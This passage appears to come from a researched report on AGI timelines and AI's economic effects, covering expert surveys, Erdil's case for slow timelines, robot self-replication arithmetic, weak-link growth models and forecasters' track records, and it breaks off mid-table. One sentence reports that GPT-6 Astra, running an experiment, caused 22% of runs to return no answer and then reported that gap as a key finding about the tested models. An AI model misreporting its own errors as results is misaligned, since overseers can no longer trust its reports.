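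But people learn new jobs in months, from a few examples and some advice, so it must be possible to learn that efficiently. If automated researchers find a method that learns this efficiently, most of the need for job data goes away. The disagreement is then whether they can find such a method inside a data center.

So far AI has been poor at this kind of learning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test, published in July, in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and showed little evidence of learning from experience. Companies have released stronger models since, and one good idea might fix this weakness.

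AI might also transform the world without learning every job. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues in an interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026) that a system trained entirely inside a data center could still leave people very little chance of competing with it. He gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Someone who agrees can accept that AI will remain bad at therapy for a long time and still give an early date for transformative AI, because that term is defined by AI's effects. The same person would give a much later date for the survey milestone that covers every occupation.

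### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tried to measure how well AI does work that computers can't grade. It gives models tasks that its employees regularly do, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. People grade the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

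*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026, none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

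*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes similar failures in an earlier round. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, even though it was given many examples. Models did better on clearly defined work, and Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

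Zero accepted tasks sounds further from success than it may be. Imagine a task with 20 requirements, and a model that meets each one independently:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model could go from failing almost everything to passing most of it without a large change in its average score. But real failures aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may be earning their points on the easier requirements. If the remaining points are for judgement, the last 18% could take longer to earn than all the points before it.

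In the November test, models also preferred their own output to better work by people. In training, companies can have an AI grade answers that can't be checked automatically, but this won't teach a model to produce better work if the grader can't recognise it.

The test covers the tasks of one small research group, so it is weak evidence about nursing or sales. It is more relevant to AI research, because planning an experiment and noticing that it has gone wrong are large parts of a researcher's job. AI research also includes the hard-to-check work that might set other jobs apart from it. If the test is evidence against early automation of office work, it also weakens the case for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

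Definitions of AGI can hide all this. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the same Fable model "almost" AGI, but defines AGI as being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick notes that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is just one task among many.

### Erdil's case for several decades

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, set out the fullest argument for a slow path in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025). His median estimate for the full automation of remote work, meaning work that people can do from home, was about 20 years, and he gave about a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less.

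Erdil doesn't think AI research will be automated long before other office work. A researcher's job is full of messy details that are easy to overlook if one thinks of it as writing code and interpreting results, so it should be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. Erdil agrees with Patel that the two will be automated fairly close together, but expects both to happen late. Lambert expects superhuman engineering soon but doesn't expect it to lead to general superintelligence. Evidence that AI is automating research therefore counts against Erdil's reason for a late date, but not Lambert's.

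The 20-year estimate is based partly on revenue. Erdil estimates that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work that could be done remotely, and asks when the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that level. It would take seven or eight years if sales kept growing at their recent percentage rate, but centuries if they grew by the same number of dollars each quarter, as they had since early 2023. Erdil prefers a forecast between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of sales. Seven doublings would take seven years at one year each, but 26 years if the first took one year and each later one took 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as long as the one before.

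So the late date depends on growth slowing. Erdil's precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue roughly doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. That precedent is reasonable, but it is only one case, and AI revenue growth had not slowed as of spring 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold a year.

A second estimate starts from computing power. Erdil thinks AI's speed and low cost on tasks it already does well are a misleading guide to how it will perform on the rest. The reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks evolution made easy for people are hard for machines. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at tasks that involve taking many actions in a row. AI may have no advantage on the last tasks to be automated,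 in which case it would need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaces.

Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips combined could perform about 4 × 10²¹, equivalent to four million brains. Matching the brains of all eight billion people would take 2,000 times as much computing power, or 11 doublings.

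But AI only has to replace the people who do remote work, and only while they are working. If they are a tenth of the world's population and work 40 of the 168 hours in a week, the target falls to about 190 million brains. Reaching it takes between five and six doublings, half as many as before. The estimate of 10¹⁵ is also very uncertain, and an efficient AI might need much less. This argument is a reason to expect a delay between the first AI that can do a job and enough AI to do everyone's, but it doesn't establish that the delay would be 20 years.

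Erdil has since moved his dates slightly earlier. By November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

### Robots, laboratories and clinical trials

Physical work makes up a large part of the economy, but data for training AI to do it are scarce. AI learned to write from text that people had already put online, but no comparable record exists of what people's hands do and feel. A robot can practise in a simulation, but simulated cloth and screws don't behave quite like real ones, and practising in the real world is slow and breaks things.

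Progress may still be quick for simple tasks. Even Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Brooks does not expect a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. The two predictions are compatible, since a robot could fold laundry without understanding anything about the household. Plumbing is closer to Brooks's test than to folding laundry, because every house is different.

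In laboratory science, AI can already do some of the thinking, but the experiments are still physical. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that of 322 proteins OpenAI designed with GPT-6.2 and had tested, 35 (about one in nine) attached to their targets.

Better thinking can speed up experimental research by shortening the design of each experiment, which saves a limited amount of time, and by reducing the number of experiments needed, which can save much more. Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with a month of design and a month in the laboratory. Instant design would cut the project from twenty months to ten. If better designs also cut the number of rounds to two, the project would take only two months. How much AI speeds up science therefore depends on how often a good theory can replace an experiment, which varies by field and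 is unknown for most of biology.

Clinical trials are harder to shorten. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. About one in ten drugs that enter trials now succeeds. AI could make that share far higher by choosing better drugs, and companies could test many at once. There would be more new medicines every year, but each would still take about as long. Some trials can be quick, as when Covid-19 vaccines went from design to authorisation in under a year. So many people were catching the disease that the benefit showed within months, and companies overlapped the stages of testing. A trial of a treatment to slow ageing could not be that quick unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

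### Robots that build robots

The opposing argument is that physical work could speed up its own growth once robots are good enough. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They also describe an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots and the factories, mines and power plants needed to make them. The larger robot workforce then builds robots faster, just as better AI researchers might build better AI.

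The world has far fewer robots than workers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier, with 542,000 installed that year. Most industrial robots are arms fixed in one place. At 9% annual growth, it would take about 77 years for them to match the number of workers in the world, roughly 3.6 billion.

Now suppose that robots do all the work of making robots, and do nothing else. Let T be the years of robot labor that go into one new robot, including its share of the mines, factories and power plants, and let each robot last ten years. The number of robots then grows at a rate of 1/T − 1/10 per year:

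| Robot labor per new robot (T) | Growth rate | Time to double | Time from 4.66 million to 3.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 9 months | 7 years |
| 2 years | 40% | 21 months | 17 years |
| 5 years | 10% | 7 years | 66 years |
| 10 years | None | Never | Never |

If T is one year, the physical economy catches up within a decade, but if T is five years, growth barely exceeds its present rate even with robots that can do everything. Nobody can measure T yet, because no robots do all of this work. Better designs would lower T as they spread, while growth would be slower if robots wore out quickly or did other jobs.

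The argument also holds only if robots do *all* the work. If people still have to do a twentieth of it, the number of robots made per hour of human labor can rise at most 20-fold, unless that part also becomes faster. T counts only labor, so it leaves out waiting, such as the years it takes to build a chip factory.

Erdil accepts a version of this loop, in which broad automation could lead to explosive growth as companies reinvest the proceeds in more chips, more factories and better technology. But he expects this only once AI has already automated much of the economy, so in his view the loop can't make automation arrive early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up first and industry to follow. If they are right about the order, a late start in robotics matters much less, because millions of automated researchers would be working on better robots.

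### Ten steps to 0.4%

One of the lowest published estimates combines nearly all these obstacles in a single calculation. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at no more than human cost. They listed ten things that would all have to happen, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities together.

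Five of the steps are technical. Someone has to invent the algorithms (60%), find a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), and get the cost of running it below $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work (16%). Companies also have to build cheap, good robots in large numbers (60%) and hugely increase the production of chips and power (46%). Multiplied together, these probabilities give 1.1%. The other five steps are that progress isn't derailed by regulation (70%), by delays that AI itself causes (90%), by war (70%), by a pandemic (90%) or by a depression (95%). Their probabilities multiply to 38%, which makes the probability of all ten steps 0.4%.

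A critic objected that this method gives low probabilities almost automatically. If five independent random numbers are each equally likely to be above or below average, their total has a one in two chance of being above its average, but requiring all five to be above average lowers the chance to one in 32. Similarly, very good algorithms can make up for expensive chips, so AI doesn't have to meet every requirement as originally set.

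Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this. Each of their probabilities is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, and some would be far lower without that condition. This fully answers the objection to the arithmetic, because multiplying such conditional probabilities is always correct, but they are very hard to estimate.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the world is "easy", so that each of five technical steps has a 90% chance of success, and a 70% chance that it is "hard", so that each has a 20% chance. On its own, each step has a 41% chance of success, and multiplying five of those chances gives 1.2%. The correct probability that all five succeed is 17.7%, almost all of it from the easy world. Each success makes it more likely that the world is easy, so the correct probabilities for the five steps, taken in order, are 41%, 66%, 83%, 88% and 90%. The published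 ones are 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%. They need not rise steadily, since some steps may be harder than others, but there is little sign that they account for early successes making later ones more likely.

The argument over learning speed was about data. The critic pointed out that AI can learn from tens of thousands of copies at once, so even human-like learning would be fast enough. The reply was that this works for games such as Go, where a computer can simulate the board and score the result, but not for driving, where companies had spent billions on cars that still learned more slowly than teenagers. Waymo's taxis show that this obstacle could be overcome, but it took a great deal of real driving.

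The cost step looks most out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that hardware and software together had to become about 100,000 times as cost-efficient. By Erdil's figures, chips should deliver 3 × 10²⁰ operations per dollar in 2045. If they improve by 35% a year, that implies about 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, or around $5 for an hour of brain-equivalent computing. If AI can use computation as efficiently as a brain does, running it would therefore cost well under $25 an hour. Raising the probability of that step alone from 16% to 80% raises the final probability from 0.4% to 2%.

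The other steps have moved less clearly. This table gives a set of invented but defensible numbers for the end of 2026. The chance of avoiding derailment rises only because three of the twenty years have passed:

| Step | 2023 estimate | Illustration for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| Faster learning than people | 40% | 65% |
| Under $25 an hour | 16% | 80% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 70% |
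| Enough chips and power | 46% | 60% |
| No derailment | 38% | 44% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **8%** |

None of the new numbers is extreme, but the result is 20 times as high. It may still be too low, because the calculation doesn't separately account for an intelligence explosion, which would make all five technical steps likely at once. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. If such an explosion meant a 50% chance that all five steps succeed by 2043, this route alone would contribute 10%, or about 4% after allowing for derailment, which is ten times the original estimate.

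## Why capable AI might change the economy slowly

A forecaster can expect AGI by 2030 and still expect fairly ordinary economic growth in 2050, for two main reasons. The work that AI can't do may hold back everything that depends on that work, and firms may take decades to use AI for the work it can do.

History gives this view some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an essay in which the economist Charles Jones points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric power, cars, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion.

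### What experts expect if AI advances rapidly

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked separately how good AI will get and what it will do to the US economy. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it, so the experts who did may not be typical.

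As in LEAP, respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, here as cheaply and reliably as people:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

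On average, the economists gave these scenarios chances of 39%, 47% and 14%. Respondents then forecast growth and labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They did so both overall, weighing every possibility, and on the assumption that each scenario comes true. This table gives the median forecasts for 2050, with growth averaged over the preceding five years:

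| | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid scenario | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 55% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 58% |

Every group's overall growth forecast for 2030 was about 2.5%. In the rapid scenario, the combined forecast of the economists and AI experts was for growth of about 4% by 2050 and a fall in labour force participation from 62% today to 55%. AI accounted for roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, and most of the rest came from trends such as an ageing population.

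These changes are large but not unprecedented, since US growth averaged about 4% between 1951 and 1973. An extra percentage point of growth also takes a long time to add up. The economists forecast that the rapid scenario would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be, about as much as it has grown since 2016.

The economists' most common explanation was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030, rising to 62% in 2050. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population.

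The forecasts may be too cautious, because the survey prominently displayed past growth rates and respondents may have stayed close to them. The rapid scenario also doesn't specify how much further AI improves between 2030 and 2050.

These answers can be consistent with those of LEAP's experts, who gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would match or exceed agriculture's by 2040. A technology can transform daily life without raising growth for long. Electricity ranks just below agriculture on the scale those experts used, and growth stayed near 2% while electricity spread.

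### What the experts disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a set of forecasts by cause.

Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 4% with rapid AI progress and 2% without it. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%, so they forecast average growth of 2.2% and 2.6%. If they learned which scenario would happen, they would make the same forecast.

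Suppose two economists both give rapid AI progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 7%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.0%. If they learn that rapid progress is coming, the gap between their forecasts widens from 0.8 to 4 percentage points.

The decomposition asks which pair real experts resemble. It also separates disagreement between forecasters from the uncertainty that each one admits to. For the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the total variance splits like this:

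| | About growth within a scenario | About which scenario happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between forecasters | 16.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. Their disagreement was almost entirely about how a given level of AI would affect the economy. The pattern was even stronger for labor force participation in 2050, where disagreement about these effects made up 39.7% of the variance and other disagreement made up 0.2%.

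Some of this disagreement may be about AI itself, since two people who both assume "rapid" progress may picture different capabilities. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small. In their written answers, respondents who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, by assuming better software and worse robots than it described.

A more important limitation is that the result depends on how much growth these economists expect from AI. The variance due to disagreement about which scenario will occur equals the squared difference in growth between scenarios times the variance in the probabilities people give. The published figures imply a growth difference of only about one percentage point for 2030. If nothing else changed, that difference would have to be about seven times as large for the two kinds of disagreement to matter equally.

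If the first pair of economists both expected 30% growth from rapid AI instead of 4%, they would forecast average growth of 4.8% and 10.4%, while disagreeing about the chance of rapid AI no more than before. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect AI to have enormous effects, while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed. A new forecast of when AGI arrives should greatly change the economic forecasts of people who expect enormous effects, but hardly affect those of the surveyed economists.

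A shorter version of the survey, which LEAP ran in February 2026, provides some evidence of this. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice as high as in the original survey, but the growth forecasts were about the same.

### Weak links

The main theoretical reason to expect modest growth is that different kinds of work depend on one another. A task that nothing else can replace, called a weak link, limits overall output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

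Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much an economy gains if machines make some of its tasks free and unlimited. They use the same kind of formula that describes how well research labor can replace chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, it becomes:

Output = 1 / (s/A + (1 − s)/B)

Here s is the share of GDP currently spent on the tasks AI takes over. A is the output of those tasks and B is the output of all the others, both as multiples of today's level. If A becomes infinite and B stays at 1, the first term falls to zero and total output rises to 1/(1 − s) times today's level.

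The arithmetic is the same as for a two-hour journey with one hour on a train and one hour on foot. An infinitely fast train would make the journey only twice as fast. If the train ride took 99% of the time, the same train would make the journey 100 times as fast.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity, or how easily one task can make up for another:

| Share of GDP that becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
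|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (all cognitive labor) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At that value, free and unlimited cognitive labor would raise GDP by less than a fifth, assuming, as they do, that cognitive labor earns half of all pay, or a third of GDP.

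This is close to the 25% gain by 2050 that economists expected in Karger's rapid scenario. But in that scenario AI is also better than people at most physical tasks. Labor accounts for two-thirds of GDP, and if AI made all of it free, output would be 1.6 times as large at an elasticity of 0.3 and three times as large at 0.5. So the economists must be assuming that much of what AI could do in 2030 would still be unused in 2050, or that the remaining tasks are even harder to replace.

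### When workers move, and when no tasks are left

The table assumes that people replaced by AI do no other work. Suppose that all tasks are alike and that people do all of them at first. If AI then does half of the tasks and everyone moves to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as many workers. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output then quadruples instead of doubling.

In general, moving the workers multiplies the gain by another 1/(1 − s), so the hundredfold gain at 99% becomes 10,000-fold. The real gain would be smaller because translators need time to retrain as nurses, and the additional nurses would also need hospitals to work in.

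If s reaches one, the formula has no limit, because human work is no longer a weak link. The economy can then use its output to build more of everything that produces output, including workers. Growth then depends on how fast it can build these inputs and on the supply of inputs it can't build, such as land.

The last few percent of tasks can therefore matter more than all the tasks automated before them. Jones and Tonetti consider a case where 5% of tasks always need people, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten classroom. Automating the other 95% raises output about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year. If machines can do the last 5% too, growth becomes explosive.

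They also simulate how automation might proceed over time, including the automation of research. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, whether or not some tasks always need people. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks still need people. (An infinite output is a sign that the model has stopped describing a real economy.)

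The inputs to these simulations are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". Their lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than workers is 3.6 percentage points a year, but it falls to 0.1 if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) objects that the model leaves out most of what makes AI different from earlier machines. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas Coey expects companies to direct research at whatever is holding them back. The model also doesn't separate self-improving AI from other research, or include digital workers that companies can add as fast as they can pay for them.

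These are good reasons to expect weak links to disappear sooner, but they don't change how much the remaining ones limit growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) likewise expects at least 30% growth by 2040, largely because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does.

Weak links limit the harm AI can do less than they limit growth. Jones points out that breaking one link can break the whole chain, so someone could use AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system. AI could therefore be very dangerous well before it has much effect on growth.

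### Small and explosive estimates

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the smallest estimates of how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year, or 0.7% over a decade. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his figures and got about 0.7 points a year, ten times as much.

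Acemoglu's estimate is small because he judged that most tasks AI could affect were low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both. He considered only AI that firms could realistically adopt in the near term, so the estimate is weak evidence about AGI.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three arguments that AI able to replace people across most or all work would cause explosive growth. It defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%.

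One argument for faster growth is that AI would let the economy produce its own workers. Today it can build more machines but not more people. If AI does the work, the economy can double both its machines and its workers, and some of the extra output pays for research that makes all of them more productive.

Suppose that doubling all machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^β, and that r is the return to research. Growth then accelerates if β + r is above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for r in the US economy, so β has to exceed 0.68. Growth would therefore accelerate even if scarce land, for example, kept output from doubling, as long as output rose by more than about 60%.

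The second argument works without any research. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for an AI worker as productive as the average American would cost $15,000, if AI uses computation as efficiently as a brain. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if the economy saves and invests at least 20% of its output, which many countries already do. The required share rises quickly with the cost:

| Hardware cost per AI worker | Share of output the economy must invest |
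|---|---|
| $6,000 | 11% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 46% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

Chips have become cheaper since 2023. If their performance per dollar has improved by 35% a year, enough chips to match a brain's computation now cost about $6,000. But an AI that needed 25 times as much computation would require $150,000 of chips, and this argument would then fail.

The third argument is that automating a great deal of work within a few years would produce very fast growth, even if that growth later slowed.

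Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They take regulation seriously as an obstacle, but think it would need lasting global cooperation. They also warn against putting much confidence in their estimate, because they apply economic models far outside the conditions in which those models have been tested.

The gap between Acemoglu's estimates and Erdil and Besiroglu's overstates how much they disagree about economics. Acemoglu's calculation assumes that AI profitably does a small part of today's work (s is a few percent in the weak-link formula), while Erdil and Besiroglu's assumes that it does nearly everything (s is close to one).

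### How long adoption takes

Narayanan and a fellow computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even if AI could do almost all work, firms might not use it for decades. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products that use them, and the slow process by which people and organizations change how they work. Methods can improve very quickly without speeding up that process much.

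Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because people will want evidence that a system is safe.

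An electric motor could not redesign the factory, so the precedent is weaker for AI that could reorganise a firm by itself or start a new one with no old habits to change. But AI can't remove a licensing law or make patients trust it, so adoption would probably still vary widely between industries.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes an economic model with much less delay. The model converts investment in chips and research into effective compute, and effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. AI then raises output, some of which pays for more chips and research. The model includes two extreme cases, one in which all the people AI replaces move smoothly to the remaining tasks and one in which they all leave the labor force.

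The GATE model includes constraints that slow growth, such as the cost of building factories and data centers quickly, and optional limits such as scarce land. But in the model, an imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions for the good of society, and AI takes over tasks according to a simple rule. GATE doesn't directly represent the managers, regulators and professional bodies in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The main disagreement is over whether organizations or physical investment will determine how fast the economy changes once AI can do a task.

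The size of the gain and the speed of adoption together determine growth. This table uses an elasticity of 0.5, leaves the replaced workers idle, and spreads the total gain evenly over the adoption period. The percentages are yearly growth on top of the usual rate:

| Share of GDP that becomes free | Total gain | Adoption takes 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 15% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
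| 90% | 10 times | 58% | 12% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 100 times | 151% | 26% | 10% |

Two forecasters who both expect AGI in 2030 could therefore expect anything from slightly faster growth to an economy that more than doubles every year. Slow adoption alone can't explain why the economists forecast only one extra percentage point of growth. If AI eventually makes 90% of GDP free, growth would rise by nearly five points even if adoption took 50 years. A forecast as low as theirs also requires assuming that AI can't automate a large part of the economy, or that the elasticity is lower.

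### What has happened by 2026

Software is the best place to look for weak links, because AI is good at coding and programmers adopted it early. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only about 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

If coding output rises 2.8-fold and releases rise 1.3-fold, the weak-link formula implies that coding is, in effect, roughly 36% of the work of releasing software. Unlimited coding output would then raise releases only about 1.6-fold, unless AI also took over work such as deciding what to build and testing it. This may understate the gain, because each release could contain more than before and because the 2.8-fold figure comes from "up to 180%", the top of a range.

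Adoption looks fast or slow depending on the measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88% of surveyed organizations used some form of AI in 2025. But the share using AI agents, which carry out work with little supervision, was below 10% in nearly every business function. A firm counts toward the 88% if one department uses a chatbot, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about reorganizing the whole firm.

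The same report cites productivity gains of 14–15% in customer support, 26% in software development and 50% in marketing output, but calls the economy-wide evidence "early and mixed". That evidence is consistent with both slow growth and the early years of fast growth. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that earlier technological revolutions appeared in economic data only years or decades later, after businesses had adapted.

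Revenue is stronger evidence of fast adoption, because customers are paying. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is equivalent to $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of US output, although some of Anthropic's sales are abroad.

Growth had slowed to 47% over the previous quarter, but that rate still amounts to nearly fivefold growth a year, enough to reach almost 25% of US output in three years. A forecaster who expects the economy to change slowly must therefore expect growth to slow much more sharply before the end of the decade.

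## Which forecasters have been right about AI so far

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but many long-range forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, revenue and other results that are now known. Since 2021, most of them have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Several prominent researchers of the 1960s made the opposite mistake and expected human-level AI within a generation.

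### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They worked partly alone and partly in teams, and could win prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Questions about 2100 will not resolve for decades, so for long-range questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the answers of other skilled forecasters. This gives people a reason to take distant questions seriously, but also to stay close to the consensus.

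The AGI question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives these median answers:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (about 30) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

These are small groups, and they stopped forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They also were not firm about their long-range views. In a survey afterwards, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

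By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due. Four were about AI's scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension), and about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what happened:

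| | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised, but they too had thought each outcome unlikely. All four outcomes reflect the same improvement in language models, so they are not independent tests.

Across all 38 questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. We can't tell from the scores whether they did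 better on AI because of this tendency or because they knew more about the field.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than the formula. The formula suited many of the questions because they were about quantities that change slowly.

### Scores and revenue since 2021

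Forecasters in an earlier, smaller contest made the same kind of error. In 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict progress on MATH. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best model scored about 50%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the contest's second year machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Steinhardt entered personal forecasts for 2023, and the results fell near the middle of each forecast's range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

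The best results on benchmarks came from a self-selected group. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began asking its readers to forecast 2025. The 421 people who took part are the volunteers whose median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030. Epoch AI scored their median forecasts together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
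|---|---|---|---|
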